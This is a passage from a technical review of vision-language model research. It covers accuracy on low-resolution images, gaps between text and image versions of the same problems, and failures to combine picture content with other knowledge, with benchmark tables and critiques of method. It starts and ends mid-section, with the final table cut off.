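The researchers attribute the effect to redundant tokens. They counted about 1,000 nearly identical visual tokens for a full-size picture and about 10 for a shrunken one, and argue that the repetition hides the pattern. But in many models a smaller picture produces fewer tokens of every kind, so the count would fall anyway. LLaVA-1.5 always produces 576 tokens, yet shrinking the pictures still raised its accuracy from 0% to 91% on hidden words and 98% on hidden objects. For that model, at least, the improvement must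 come from the lost detail, not from fewer tokens.

The scores after shrinking may be somewhat too high. If a model failed the direct question, the researchers asked another that named the hidden word or object, and the model could pass by agreeing. Every picture in the set has hidden content, so the test can't catch a model that says yes to everything. Shrinking may also work less well for other researchers. *Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) reports that questioning a model about several filtered versions of each HC-Bench picture worked substantially better than shrinking alone, so shrinking alone can hardly have brought their model close to 100%.

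### A fair target

HC-Bench is unusual in that people can solve it, so a wrong answer clearly shows a weakness in the model. A wrong answer about a picture of 16 × 16 pixels is less clear evidence of one. A measure such as WAR compares each model with its own full-size accuracy, so a perfect score would require naming a species of flower as reliably from 256 pixels as from 50,176. That is impossible if the petals of two species differ only in a detail smaller than one of the 256 pixels.

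The most informative comparison would be with people looking at the same degraded pictures. If people can name the flower and the model can't, the model has failed to use evidence that is in the picture. If both fail, the score mostly reflects how degraded the picture is. Li and colleagues write that people are remarkably robust to changes in resolution, but Res-Bench doesn't measure this. HC-Bench and VLM-RobustBench have no human scores either, even though HC-Bench's design depends on what people can see. These benchmarks therefore can't show how much of a model's drop in performance was avoidable.

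The scoring could also be fairer. A model that calls a blurry bald eagle a vulture gets the same zero as one that calls it a teapot. "A large bird of prey" would be a better answer than either, and saying that the picture is too poor to tell may be the most useful answer in practice. A test with a fixed list of species can't give credit for either of these answers.

Where human scores are missing, training results give some evidence of how much of a model's loss of accuracy on low-resolution pictures is avoidable. If training improves the model's accuracy on these pictures without giving it more pixels, at least that much of the earlier loss was avoidable.

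### Restoring detail and training without it

One remedy is super-resolution, in which a second model enlarges the picture and fills in plausible detail. Whether this helps depends on how much detail the original picture retains. Li and colleagues used it to double the size of 224-pixel pictures, and the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL rose from 44.5% to 47.3%. With real 448-pixel pictures, the model scored 53.2%, so super-resolution recovered about a third of the difference.

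Some of the benefit of super-resolution may come from the larger canvas. When the researchers put a blank border around the 448-pixel pictures to make them 896 pixels, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 55.3%. Super-resolution to the same size gave 55.8%, half a point more. Larger borders helped less, and at 1,344 pixels accuracy fell to 52.5%, below the score without a border.

Super-resolution lowered accuracy on 16 × 16 images. Pathak and colleagues tried five methods with an EVA-CLIP model that scored 25.0% without them. Accuracy fell to 20.9% with the best method and to 8.8% with the worst. With so few pixels to work from, a super-resolution model has to generate most of the picture, and the added detail can resemble the wrong category.

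Their own method, LR-TK0, changes how the model processes the small picture. It adds a set of learned numbers to the patch vectors before every layer, while the original model stays frozen. The training works as follows:

1. An image generator draws pictures from 7,000 captions, about 30 for each caption.
2. The original model turns each full-size picture into a vector, which serves as the target.
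3. The model with the added numbers processes the same picture at full size and at several reduced sizes.
4. Training adjusts the added numbers to bring all of its vectors close to the target and keep them away from the targets of other pictures.

The training uses no category labels and none of the 15 test datasets. At 16 × 16, the EVA-CLIP model from the table above improved from 28.1% to 31.3%, and its WAR rose from 30.7 to 35.4. At full size it lost 0.6 points. A MetaCLIP model gained more at 16 × 16, from 23.4% to 30.2%, but lost 1.5 points at full size. Since the pictures contained no new detail, a few points of the original drop must have been avoidable.

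How the numbers are added seems to matter less than the training. An older technique, which places 50 extra tokens beside the patches and only before the first layer, reached a WAR of 35.5 at 16 × 16 with the same training. The researchers' own design did better at 32 × 32, with 66.4 against 64.1. Retraining part of the model's original weights instead of freezing them made it less robust than the original model.

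RP-OPSD, which Zhu and colleagues published in July 2026, applies a similar idea to answering models. The student is a model that receives a picture at half its width and height, and the teacher is a copy of the same model that receives the full picture. The student writes eight answers to each question. At every token, the teacher reads the student's answer so far and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training then makes the student's probabilities more like the teacher's by reducing

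d = Σ [p log(p/r) − p + r]

where p is the student's probability for a token, r is the teacher's, and the sum runs over the 100 tokens that the teacher considers most likely. The sum is zero when the two agree on all 100. Suppose a jacket is too small for the student to make out its colour. It might give "red" a probability of 0.2 while the teacher gives it 0.6, which adds about 0.18 to the sum. After each update, the teacher's parameters move 5% of the way toward the student's. The method needs only pictures and questions, with no correct answers or marked regions.

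Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 9B in this way on about 5,300 examples. Its average on five benchmarks with half-size pictures rose from 71.45% to 77.54%, but its scores on full-size pictures rose too:

| Benchmark | Full size, before | Full size, after | Half size, before | Half size, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 84.8% | 91.1% | 69.6% | 81.7% |
| VisualProbe | 41.9% | 57.0% | 34.8% | 49.7% |
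| HR-Bench 4K | 84.8% | 86.5% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| Average of all five | 77.7% | 82.3% | 71.5% | 77.5% |

The gap between full-size and half-size pictures narrowed only from 6.2 to 4.8 points, so most of the improvement is in finding and describing small things generally, rather than in handling poor pictures specifically. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples, with correct answers, also raised the full-size V* score to 91.1%. The researchers don't report how that model does on half-size pictures, so it isn't clear how much of the half-size gain depends on having a teacher with a better view.

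Zhu and colleagues tested whether the student benefits from the missing detail or from the smaller picture size. In one version, they halved the student's pictures and then enlarged them back to their original size. The trained model averaged 81.9% on eight full-size benchmarks, compared with 82.7% when the student's pictures stayed small. They take this to confirm that enlarging a picture doesn't recover its detail. But the student lacked the same detail in both versions, so the difference suggests that the smaller size itself contributed to the training.

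The half-size pictures in these tests are also much sharper than security footage. A typical V* photograph still measures about 1,120 × 790 pixels after halving, and many of its details remain visible. At 16 × 16 pixels, a student model could often match its teacher only by guessing from context, and training it to guess might make it more confident about things the picture doesn't show.

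## The same problem given as text and as an image

Many models solve fewer maths problems from sharp pictures of the printed text than from the same words typed into the prompt. Rarity and low resolution should not be the cause, since the letters and digits are common and easy to read. Researchers measure the difference with rendered text, drawing the words of a problem onto a blank background so that only the form of the input changes. The text-image accuracy gap is accuracy on the typed version minus accuracy on the picture.

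### Copying the picture before solving it

A model might do worse on the picture simply because it misreads some of the words. Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, checked for this with MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. They gave each problem to four small open models in three forms:

- Text: the typed problem.
- Picture: the problem in black letters on a white background.
- Transcription: the model copies out the text in the picture, then receives its own copy as a typed problem.

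A typed instruction asked for step-by-step reasoning every time. If misreading explained the whole gap, a model would do as badly on its own transcription as on the picture. The researchers therefore split the gap in two:

text − picture = (text − transcription) + (transcription − picture)

The first difference is the accuracy lost through copying. The second is what the model still loses when it works directly from the picture, which the researchers call the reasoning-access gap. Qwen2.5-VL 3B scored 50.87% on text, 52.93% on its own transcriptions and 39.93% on pictures:

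50.87 − 39.93 = (50.87 − 52.93) + (52.93 − 39.93)

10.94 = −2.06 + 13.00

This model did slightly better on its own copies than on the originals, so copying errors explain none of its gap. The other three models show much the same pattern:

| Model | Text | Transcription | Picture | Gap | Lost in copying | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 1B | 45.1% | 44.7% | 37.3% | 7.8 | 0.3 | 7.5 |
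| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 50.9% | 52.9% | 39.9% | 10.9 | −2.1 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 63.8% | 64.8% | 58.3% | 5.5 | −1.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 75.5% | 76.4% | 70.9% | 4.7 | −0.9 | 5.5 |

The control is good evidence that these models can read the problems, but weaker evidence that they read them correctly while solving them, because the copying happens in a separate run. A model solving a problem doesn't have to write out every symbol, as it does when copying, so it could misread an exponent and carry on. Such a misreading would count toward the remainder.

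Lau and colleagues also report that Qwen3-VL 8B correctly copied 92% of the problems it got wrong as pictures. We can conclude little from this, because the model correctly copied 97% of all the problems. It would also have got many of the same problems wrong as text. It failed on 144 pictures in this count and about 122 typed problems.

In two of the published examples, Qwen2.5-VL 7B did the mathematics correctly but didn't answer the question asked. Given a picture of the question "What power of 4 is equal to 8?", it found that the exponent is 3/2 but gave 4^(3/2) as its final answer. In the other problem, someone has forgotten how to divide 10 by 2/3 and wants to know what number to multiply 10 by. The model found the right multiplication, 10 × 3/2, but answered 15 instead of 3/2. These errors don't look like failures of reasoning, but they are selected examples, so we can't tell how much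 of the gap comes from such errors.

Giving a model both versions doesn't restore its accuracy either. Qwen2.5-VL 3B scored 43.3% when it received the typed problem with the picture, 7.6 points below its score on the typed problem alone. The other three models also did worse with both than with text. The prompt introduced the typed problem as a description of the image, which may have contributed to the drop. But *Do Vision-Language Models Truly Perform Vision Reasoning?* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison using CrossMath, a benchmark whose problems come as text, as pictures and as both. The Qwen models tested there did best on text alone, according to a summary in *A failure of Imagination* (2026). CrossMath also has versions with a beige background and with a different font and colour, which help to check whether a result depends on one style of picture.

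### Newer and larger models

Lau and colleagues repeated the comparison of text and pictures on three newer models, adding GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | MATH-500, text | MATH-500, picture | GPQA Diamond, text | GPQA Diamond, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.9% | 93.8% | 82.0% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.7% | 94.0% | 76.1% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 97.0% | 94.2% | 73.9% | 65.6% |

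The gap on MATH-500 is small, partly because these models solve nearly all of the problems in either form. On the harder science questions in GPQA Diamond, the gap averages 7.5 points. These results lack the transcription control, so the models may have misread more of the science questions, which can contain dense formulas and notation. GPQA Diamond also has only 198 questions, so Gemini's drop of 4.2 points amounts to about eight questions.

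Some strong models have almost no gap. In *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 scored 81.3% on the larger main set of GPQA when the questions were given as text and 80.1% when they were given as images. Its gap was also under 1.5 points on three other tests. None of these experiments included GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

### Whether the answers agree

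Even with equal accuracy, a model may solve different problems in each form. To measure agreement directly, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, built a benchmark called REST. It asks every question as text, as a picture, and in a mixed form that is part typed and part picture. Its consistency score is

consistency = questions with the same answer in all three forms / all questions

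The questions come from three existing tests and a new set of simultaneous equations. The researchers left out questions longer than 800 characters and any with mathematical markup, which can be transcribed in more than one way. They also had each model transcribe every picture, and the main scores count only the questions where the model got every letter and digit right.

The 15 models scored between 6.6% and 90.7%. Here are six of them, with their accuracy on the questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects:

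| Model | Consistency | MMLU, text | MMLU, picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7% | 89.3% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3% | 90.1% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 84.7% | 83.3% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 84.4% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 54.3% | 81.6% | 78.4% |
| Phi-3.5 | 19.4% | 61.1% | 32.5% |

Excluding questions with transcription errors raised no model's consistency by more than 1.6 points. Like the control on MATH-500, this suggests that misreading explains little of the inconsistency.

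However, consistency is hard to interpret on its own because it depends heavily on accuracy. Two correct answers always agree, but two wrong answers to an open-ended question rarely do. A model guessing at random among four options would give the same answer all three times in 1 of 16 cases, or about 6%, so the lowest score, 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2 Tiny, is close to chance. It would also help to compare answers to two slightly reworded typed versions. If a model changes its answer whenever the wording changes, it is unstable in general, and the picture may not be the cause.

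The new equations test whether models do better with text only because they saw the older questions as text in training. The equations use only digits and the letters A to E, and nearly every model transcribed them perfectly. The researchers conclude that models inherently do better with text, but the results are mixed. Gemma 3 12B scored 84.0% on text and 76.0% on pictures, and Qwen2.5-VL 32B scored 87.2% and 75.2%. But six of the 15 models did better on pictures, including InternVL3 2B, which scored 14.0% on text and 33.3% on pictures. Having seen the older questions in training may therefore explain some of the advantage of text on those tests.

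### Colour, resolution and token count

A second benchmark, REST+, presents each of 1,085 MMLU questions as text and as ten images. Nine of the images combine three fonts with three resolutions (50, 100 and 200 dots per inch), and the tenth uses coloured letters. InternVL3 14B had the highest consistency score, 72.1%, and GPT-5-mini dropped to 67.6%. Some decline was inevitable because a model has to give the same answer to many more versions of each question.

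Lower resolution reduced consistency mostly by causing reading errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed 94.3% of the questions correctly at 200 dots per inch but 57.4% at 50, and its consistency fell from 76.3% to 53.6%. InternVL3 14B transcribed the questions equally well at both resolutions, and its consistency fell by less than 5 percentage points.

Most models did better with red or yellow letters than with black ones, several by more than 5% of their original score. The reason isn't obvious, and the samples are small. Each question has one coloured version, in one of six colours, so each colour covers only about 180 questions if the researchers used the colours equally often.

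The three fonts, one of them cursive, made almost no difference. But Sun and colleagues report that changing the font can shift accuracy by up to 38 points, with a handwriting font lowering it most. Two of their models still transcribed the handwriting well, getting between 0.9% and 6.1% of words wrong. The two teams used different fonts and prompts, so the results may not conflict.

A model may need many more tokens to read text from an image than to read the same text directly. InternVL3 14B used about 1,600 visual tokens for questions that take 160 text tokens, with roughly the same accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL 32B was the exception among the open models. With images at 50 dots per inch, it used an average of 104 visual tokens instead of 142 text tokens and scored 1.8 points higher.

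### The embedding gap

A model's vectors for a picture can lie far from its vectors for the matching text. This distance, called the embedding gap, may cause the accuracy gap, because a language model that learned to reason from text vectors may work less well on vectors that differ from them.

To test for a connection, van Sprang and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet pictures and their labels. They averaged the vectors of each picture and of each label, then used cosine similarity to find the label closest to each picture:

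similarity score = pictures whose closest label is the right one / all pictures

The researchers calculated the similarity score at every layer of the model and kept the highest value. They also repeated the test with pictures of the written labels. Among the open models from REST, those with higher similarity scores tended to be more consistent.

The correlation is weak support for the explanation. It rests on at most eleven models, and a better model is likely to do well on both measures anyway. The score also doesn't measure the size of the embedding gap. It would be 100% even if every picture vector were far from every label vector, as long as each picture was slightly closer to its own label than to the others. As a more direct test, the researchers suggest that future work train a model to make the two kinds of vector more alike and see whether its consistency improves.

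### Shorter answers to pictures

Sun and colleagues' simpler explanation is that models show less of their working when the problem is a picture. They tested seven models on rendered text, using a picture format from earlier work that includes ReadBench, a 2025 test of how well models read dense text. In one problem, a hiker on a 12-mile trail walks the first six miles in two hours, and the model must find how fast she has to walk the rest to average four miles an hour overall. Given the typed problem, Qwen3-VL 8B worked out that she has one hour left for six miles and correctly answered 6. Given the picture, it wrote only "12".

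On GSM8K, the set of school-level word problems that this one comes from, the model wrote an average of 121.5 words for typed problems and 3.7 for pictures. The paper's abstract reports outputs 8.6 to 85 times shorter for most models. In an extra experiment, the researchers added "Please think step-by-step." to the text inside the picture:

| Model | Text | Picture | Picture with added sentence | Own transcription |
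|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% | not tested | 68.2% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 95.1% | 94.9% | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 87.0% | 94.8% |
| InternVL3 8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 70.6% | 87.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 19.5% | 24.8% | 40.4% | 20.2% |
| Pixtral 12B | 3.8% | 8.1% | 73.2% | 55.1% |

Qwen3-VL 8B recovered 56 of the 63 points it had lost when the sentence was added. This is strong evidence that missing steps caused most of the model's gap.

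Only two of the seven models have a large gap in this table, though, and the two at the bottom score very poorly even with text. The standard instruction told models to put only the final answer inside a pair of tags. This seems to have led Pixtral to skip the working in both forms, and it averaged just 115 characters per typed problem. Adding one sentence that asked for steps raised its score on pictures from 8.1% to 73.2%, so it could do the mathematics. The experiment therefore partly measures how each model interprets an ambiguous instruction.

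The transcription column also shows that the control can go wrong. GPT-5.2 solved 96.5% of the problems from pictures but only 68.2% from its own transcriptions. By the formula, copying would account for a loss of 28 points, but the model plainly had no trouble reading the pictures, so something else in the two-step procedure must have lowered its score. In 15 of 300 transcriptions checked separately, two other models followed the instruction printed in the picture instead of copying it.

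InternVL3 8B fits the explanation less well. On GSM8K, it wrote slightly more for pictures than for typed problems (142 words against 131), yet its accuracy was 35 points lower on the pictures. On MMLU, it wrote 122 words for pictures and 5 for text, and still did worse on the pictures. The researchers note that on MMLU the model often copied the question before answering, so a long output doesn't always contain much reasoning.

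The researchers also sorted 5,245 wrong answers by type. Calculation errors made up 16.7% of the errors on pictures and 11.1% of those on text, as we would expect if models skipped steps. But the difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared errors from the same model on the same test.

### Whether both explanations can be right

Differences in output length can't explain the gap that Lau and colleagues found. Their prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the models wrote about as much for typed problems as for pictures. Qwen3-VL 8B averaged 949 tokens for typed problems and 985 for pictures, while Qwen2.5-VL 3B averaged 548 and 519. Copying a short problem into the answer would take up only a small part of outputs this long.

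The two explanations are nevertheless compatible. Both teams tested Qwen3-VL 8B, which scored 63 points lower on pictures than on text when the instruction didn't ask for working. With the added sentence asking for it, the model's picture score was 6.6 points below its ordinary text score, close to the 4.7-point gap on MATH-500. The tests and prompts differ, so the similarity may be partly luck. Still, most likely a picture can make a model skip its reasoning, which lowers its score a great deal, and a smaller loss remains when the model does reason.

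Lau and colleagues attribute this smaller loss to a failure to engage abilities that text engages. To look for it inside the model, they compared its vectors for typed problems with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The main directions in which the two sets of vectors differ form what they call a reasoning subspace. They then measured how much of the vector for a picture problem lies in that subspace:

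activation = |Ph| / |h|

where h is the vector and P projects it onto the subspace. Activation was higher for problems that the models solved, with correlations of about 0.37 to 0.43. In Qwen3-VL 8B it rose from 0.315 to 0.377 after the researchers trained the model on picture problems.

This correlation doesn't establish a cause, because easy problems might produce both higher activation and more correct answers. A more direct experiment put the trained model's visual vectors into the untrained model. This raised the untrained model's accuracy on pictures from 70.9% to 75.2%, compared with 82.4% for the trained model, so the vectors alone produced over a third of the improvement. The model copied 484 of 500 problems correctly both before and after training, which favours the access explanation over the possibility that the new vectors made the symbols easier to read. However, the model may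 still have read the symbols better while solving the problems.

Prompting Qwen2.5-VL 3B to describe the picture before solving the problem raised its accuracy on the image version from 39.9% to 52.1%, slightly above its accuracy on the text version. The same prompt changed the other three models' scores by less than half a point.

### Cases where the picture does better

A model can do better with images than with text. On QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% when it received a paper as text and 77.3% when it received images of the pages. Sun and colleagues suggest that models do well on real documents because they trained on many of them, but that familiarity explains only about 6 of the 25 points, since GPT-5.2 also scored 70.9% on images of the plain text. The text version must have caused some difficulty, perhaps because of its length or formatting.

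Their other test with real documents, SQuAD, gave the opposite result. InternVL3.5 8B scored 98% on typed Wikipedia passages, 91% on plain renderings and 84% on screenshots of the web pages. The test has only 100 questions, and the screenshots sometimes show a different version of the passage, so the form of the input may not explain all of the difference.

A picture can also suit the task better. *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (2026) reports results on SPaRC, a set of spatial grid puzzles. Qwen3.5 397B solved 38.0% of them from a text description and 48.4% from pictures with symbols written on the board. Gemma 4 31B solved 16.6% from text and 26.2% from pictures. The comparison favours pictures because it uses the best of several picture formats but only one text format, and people solved 98% of the puzzles from text. Still, a list of cells is probably a poor way to present a layout,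 and a model can lose more from that than it gains from having typed input.

### Training on pictures of text

Sun and colleagues tried to close the gap by training models on their own reasoning. They collected a model's reasoning traces for typed problems, kept those with correct answers, and trained the model to produce the same traces from pictures of the problems. With about 7,000 examples from GSM8K, Qwen3-VL 8B's accuracy on pictures rose from 30.7% to 92.7%. Training only the language model was enough to reach this accuracy, while training only the vision encoder gave 85.3%. Keeping the traces with wrong answers made little difference, so the model seems to have learned mainly to write out its reasoning.

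A smaller gap isn't always an improvement. After the same model was trained on MMLU questions, its gap on MMLU shrank from 7.4 points to 0.5, mostly because its accuracy on text fell from 78.4% to 72.2%. Its accuracy on pictures rose by only 0.7 points.

Lau and colleagues' method, TIGER, trains a model only on problems that it solves when given as text but fails when given as images. They found between 1,586 and 4,043 such problems for each model among about 45,000 maths problems with verified solutions. They trained the models on the image versions with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same problem. The reward depended almost entirely on the final answer. Qwen2.5-VL 3B's score on the image version of MATH-500 rose from 39.9% to 58.8%, above the 50.9% it had scored on the text version before training.

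The models also improved on ordinary diagrams, which the training didn't include. But practice at mathematics could produce this improvement without any change in how the models handle pictures. The researchers therefore trained another copy of each model on the typed versions of the same problems. The following figures are average gains in percentage points over four tests with real diagrams and other visual problems (MathVista, MathVerse, MathVision and EMMA):

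| Model | Trained on typed problems | Trained on pictures |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 1B | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 2.3 | 6.0 |

Across the four models, training on typed problems produced 1.8 points of the 3.8-point gain, so the remaining 2 points are the better estimate of what the pictures added. Much of Qwen3-VL 8B's advantage comes from MathVerse, where it improved by 11.3 points with pictures and 3.0 with typed problems. One version of MathVerse prints the question inside the diagram, so if the researchers used that version, the test partly measures the skill they trained.

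Other research finds that training on text can improve performance on visual tasks. *X-Reasoner* (2025) describes a version of Qwen2.5-VL 7B trained to reason using only text examples. It outperformed the original on visual tasks, even after the researchers removed the questions that either model could answer without the picture.

Training models to imitate text solutions improved their performance on images less reliably than reinforcement learning did. Lau and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning on text solutions paired with pictures, which is close to what Sun and colleagues did. It raised Qwen3-VL 8B's score on the MATH-500 pictures from 70.9% to 77.1% but lowered its score on EMMA, a test of visual reasoning in several sciences, from 30.6% to 24.1%. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, training barely changed scores on the version of MMMU-Pro that puts the whole question into a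 picture, though InternVL3 8B gained 6 to 7 points on the standard version, which has typed questions with separate pictures.

*Generalizing from SIMPLE to HARD Visual Reasoning* (2025) suggests teaching models to convert a picture into text before reasoning about it. Models trained on simple visual tasks did better on harder ones if they also learned this step, and they could later keep the benefit without writing out the conversion. The method best suits pictures whose relevant content can be fully put into words, such as a page of print.

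## Questions that need the picture and something else

Some questions require joint inference, which means that the answer follows from the picture and something else together, but from neither alone. For example, to find which door on a floor plan violates the fire regulations printed underneath, a model needs both the plan and the regulations. The other information can be text in the prompt or a fact the model learned in training, such as an actor's birthplace. A picture of a printed maths problem, by contrast, contains the whole problem, so a model that reads it correctly needs no other information.

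### Six ways to spread the facts

*Compose and Fuse* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses small logic puzzles to control where each piece of evidence appears. From the fact "Erin is friendly" and the rule "Friendly person is purple", a model should conclude that Erin is purple. It chooses from four conclusions, so guessing would score 25%. The facts come as sentences, as simple diagrams that link a name to a property, or as synthetic speech. The rules are always in text, so even when the only fact is in a diagram, the model has to combine the diagram with the text.

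The researchers spread the facts over the three forms in six patterns:

- Equivalence: the sentence, the diagram and the speech all give "Erin is friendly".
- Alternative: the diagram gives "Erin is friendly", the sentence "Erin is purple" and the speech "Erin is red". Friendly, purple and red people are all clean, so any one of these facts is enough.
- Entailment: the three facts are "Erin is bouncy", "Erin is bright" and "Erin is friendly". Bouncy people are bright, bright people are friendly, and friendly people are purple.
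- Independence: the diagram gives "Erin is friendly", while the other two facts, "Dan is sleepy" and "Erin is spiky", are irrelevant.
- Contradictory: Erin is friendly in the diagram, red in the sentence and blue in the speech, and each property leads to a different answer option.
- Complementary: Erin is friendly in the diagram, purple in the sentence and red in the speech, and only a person with all three properties is clean.

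They tested four open models with between 5.6 and 8 billion parameters: Baichuan-Omni-1.5, Qwen2.5-Omni, MiniCPM-o 2.6 and Phi-4 Multimodal. The averages below leave out the contradictory pattern, which has no single right answer and only shows which source a model follows.

| Pattern | Diagrams only | Text only | All three forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | 81.0% | 96.4% | 90.7% |
| Alternative | 86.0% | 97.0% | 98.7% |
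| Entailment | 86.0% | 96.0% | 77.9% to 83.2% |
| Independence | 65.3% | 94.5% | 70.3% |
| Complementary | 73.2% | 94.6% | 52.0% |

Adding other forms to text helped only when they provided a separate way to reach the answer, and even then the gain was under 2 points. Irrelevant facts lowered accuracy more when they came in a different form from the deciding fact. Accuracy was 80.2% when the deciding fact was in a sentence and the irrelevant facts were in a diagram and speech, compared with 94.5% when everything was in text.

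Wang and colleagues interpret the entailment result as a failure to follow a chain of reasoning across different forms of input. But the example doesn't require the model to combine the facts. "Erin is friendly" leads directly to "purple", and each of the other facts leads to it through the written rules. The comparison scores come from puzzles with only one deciding fact, so the drop may show that extra facts distract the models.

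The complementary pattern, which replaces two of the three diagram facts with easier forms, is the real test of joint inference. Three of the four models fell far below their diagram-only scores, and Baichuan got just 30.2%. Phi-4 hardly fell, from 80.0% to 79.1%. If the models' only problem were reading diagrams, their scores should have risen. Since one fact is always in speech, some of the failures may have nothing to do with pictures. The wrong options match what a model would conclude if it missed one fact, so just ignoring the speech would be enough to get a puzzle wrong.

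To find the cause, the researchers examined three of the models on the independence puzzles. The models were nearly perfect at identifying which fact appeared in the input, and they reasoned well from text, but they did worse when they had to do both. The researchers call this a task-composition bottleneck. Accuracy improved substantially with a two-step prompt that first asks for a list of all the facts, then gives the rules and the question. In a published example, Qwen2.5-Omni listed the right facts but attributed every one to the wrong source. It still solved the puzzle because the answer depends only on the facts.

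The second bottleneck is in how the models weigh the different forms. Attention turns a score for each item into a share of the total:

share = softmax(score / T)

The temperature T is normally 1, and raising it makes the shares more equal. For two items with scores of 2 and 0, the shares are 88% and 12% at T = 1, but 75% and 25% at T = 1.8. Raising T in the first four layers improved Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy, while changing it in later layers had little effect. This is direct evidence that early attention contributes to the errors, though only in one model. More even attention also gives irrelevant facts a larger share, so the improvement suggests the model had been favouring some forms of input regardless of their content.

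### Recognizing someone and recalling a fact

To answer "Where was this actor born?", a model has to recognize the actor in the photograph and then recall a birthplace. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) introduces PopVQA, a dataset built to separate these steps. The dataset has 15,395 pictures of popular subjects, mostly celebrities but also landmarks, paintings and brand logos. Each subject has at least two questions, which the researchers generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They removed questions that the picture alone could answer, such as those about eye colour.

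The test has three steps:

1. Show the model the picture and ask for the subject's name. If the name is wrong, leave the subject out.
2. Ask about the picture, for example "Who is the spouse of the subject of this image?"
3. Ask the same question with the name, for example "Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?"

The first step rules out a simple failure to recognize the subject. All five models still did worse with the picture:

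| Model | Subjects recognized | Named | Shown | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 925 | 45.3% | 27.6% | 17.7 |
| LLaVA-MORE 8B, CLIP encoder | 844 | 37.8% | 21.6% | 16.3 |
| LLaVA-MORE 8B, SigLIP encoder | 660 | 37.7% | 20.1% | 17.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 1,286 | 65.6% | 53.4% | 12.1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 47.6% | 43.3% | 4.3 |

Each model answers questions only about subjects it recognized, so the losses are easier to compare than the accuracies. A common mistake was to answer a question about someone's spouse or child with the name of the person in the picture. Some pictures also contained useful clues, which reduced the measured loss. A French national team shirt, for example, suggests that an athlete speaks French.

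*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test of 14 models, with 1,000 questions for each. One question shows the Perito Moreno Glacier and asks which country it is in. Eleven models scored lower when shown a picture of the subject than their language models did when given its name. The four LLaVA models lost between 11 and 18 points and the much larger Pixtral Large lost 12, but four of the eleven losses were 4 points or less.

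For models built on a separate language model, the questions that named their subject went to the original language model. The measured drop in accuracy therefore includes the effect of any knowledge lost during training on pictures. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by giving both versions of each question to the same model.

### When recognition comes too late

Text-only models have a similar difficulty. To answer "Who is the mother of the inventor of transistors?", a model must first identify the inventor. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) found that early layers tend to resolve this first step and later layers use the result to find the answer. If the first step finishes too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact needed for the second. Copying a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one let the model use those early layers again, and it then often answered correctly.

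When a question shows a photograph of Robin Williams instead of naming him, the model must first recognize him, which may leave too few layers to recall facts about him. Cohen and colleagues looked for this delay by running LLaVA-1.5 7B on two pictures, such as LeBron James and the Spotify logo. At one layer, they replaced the vectors for the first picture with those for the second. After a swap at layer 14 or earlier, the model always named the second subject. After a swap at around layer 20 of 32 or later, it usually named the first. The information that determines the name therefore seems to reach the rest of the sequence mainly between these layers.

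Venhoff and colleagues trained probes to identify the subject of a picture from the vectors for the words of the question. In three LLaVA models, the probes did poorly until the middle or late layers. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which had lost little or no accuracy when the subject was shown in a picture, the probes did well from the first layers onward. This matches the difference in accuracy, but Gemma and Qwen also had far more training with pictures, which could have improved recall in other ways.

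A more direct experiment used questions that the LLaVA models got wrong and their original language models got right. In a language model, the early feed-forward parts, which process each position separately, help retrieve facts about a named subject. The researchers copied the output of these parts into the LLaVA models, which corrected 35% of the answers on average. Inserting it at random positions corrected 16%, so the choice of position mattered, but the researchers had given their method an advantage by choosing the position that most favoured the language model's answer. Copying LLaVA's own later vectors back into earlier layers corrected only 13%, and it should have helped more if late recognition were the whole problem.

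Cohen and colleagues also report evidence against the simplest version of the explanation. They froze the picture's vectors at an early layer of the LLaVA-MORE models, so later layers could not develop them further, but the models could still name many of the subjects. Recall should be easier for these subjects, because more layers remain after recognition. Yet the loss from showing them was slightly larger than for the others, at 18.2 points against 15.4 with the CLIP encoder and 18.3 against 17.0 with SigLIP. The researchers suggest that the identity may be present in the visual tokens early but reach the words of the question only in the middle layers. That would fit both sets of results, but the delay would then be in passing on the identity, not in recognizing the subject.

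### Naming the subject first

If the name arrives too late inside the network, the model can write it down first and then answer. The name is then ordinary text, which every layer can process from the beginning. Venhoff and colleagues tested this with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. The table gives their results for seven of the models:

| Model | Named | Shown | Named, with steps | Shown, with steps |
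|---|---|---|---|---|
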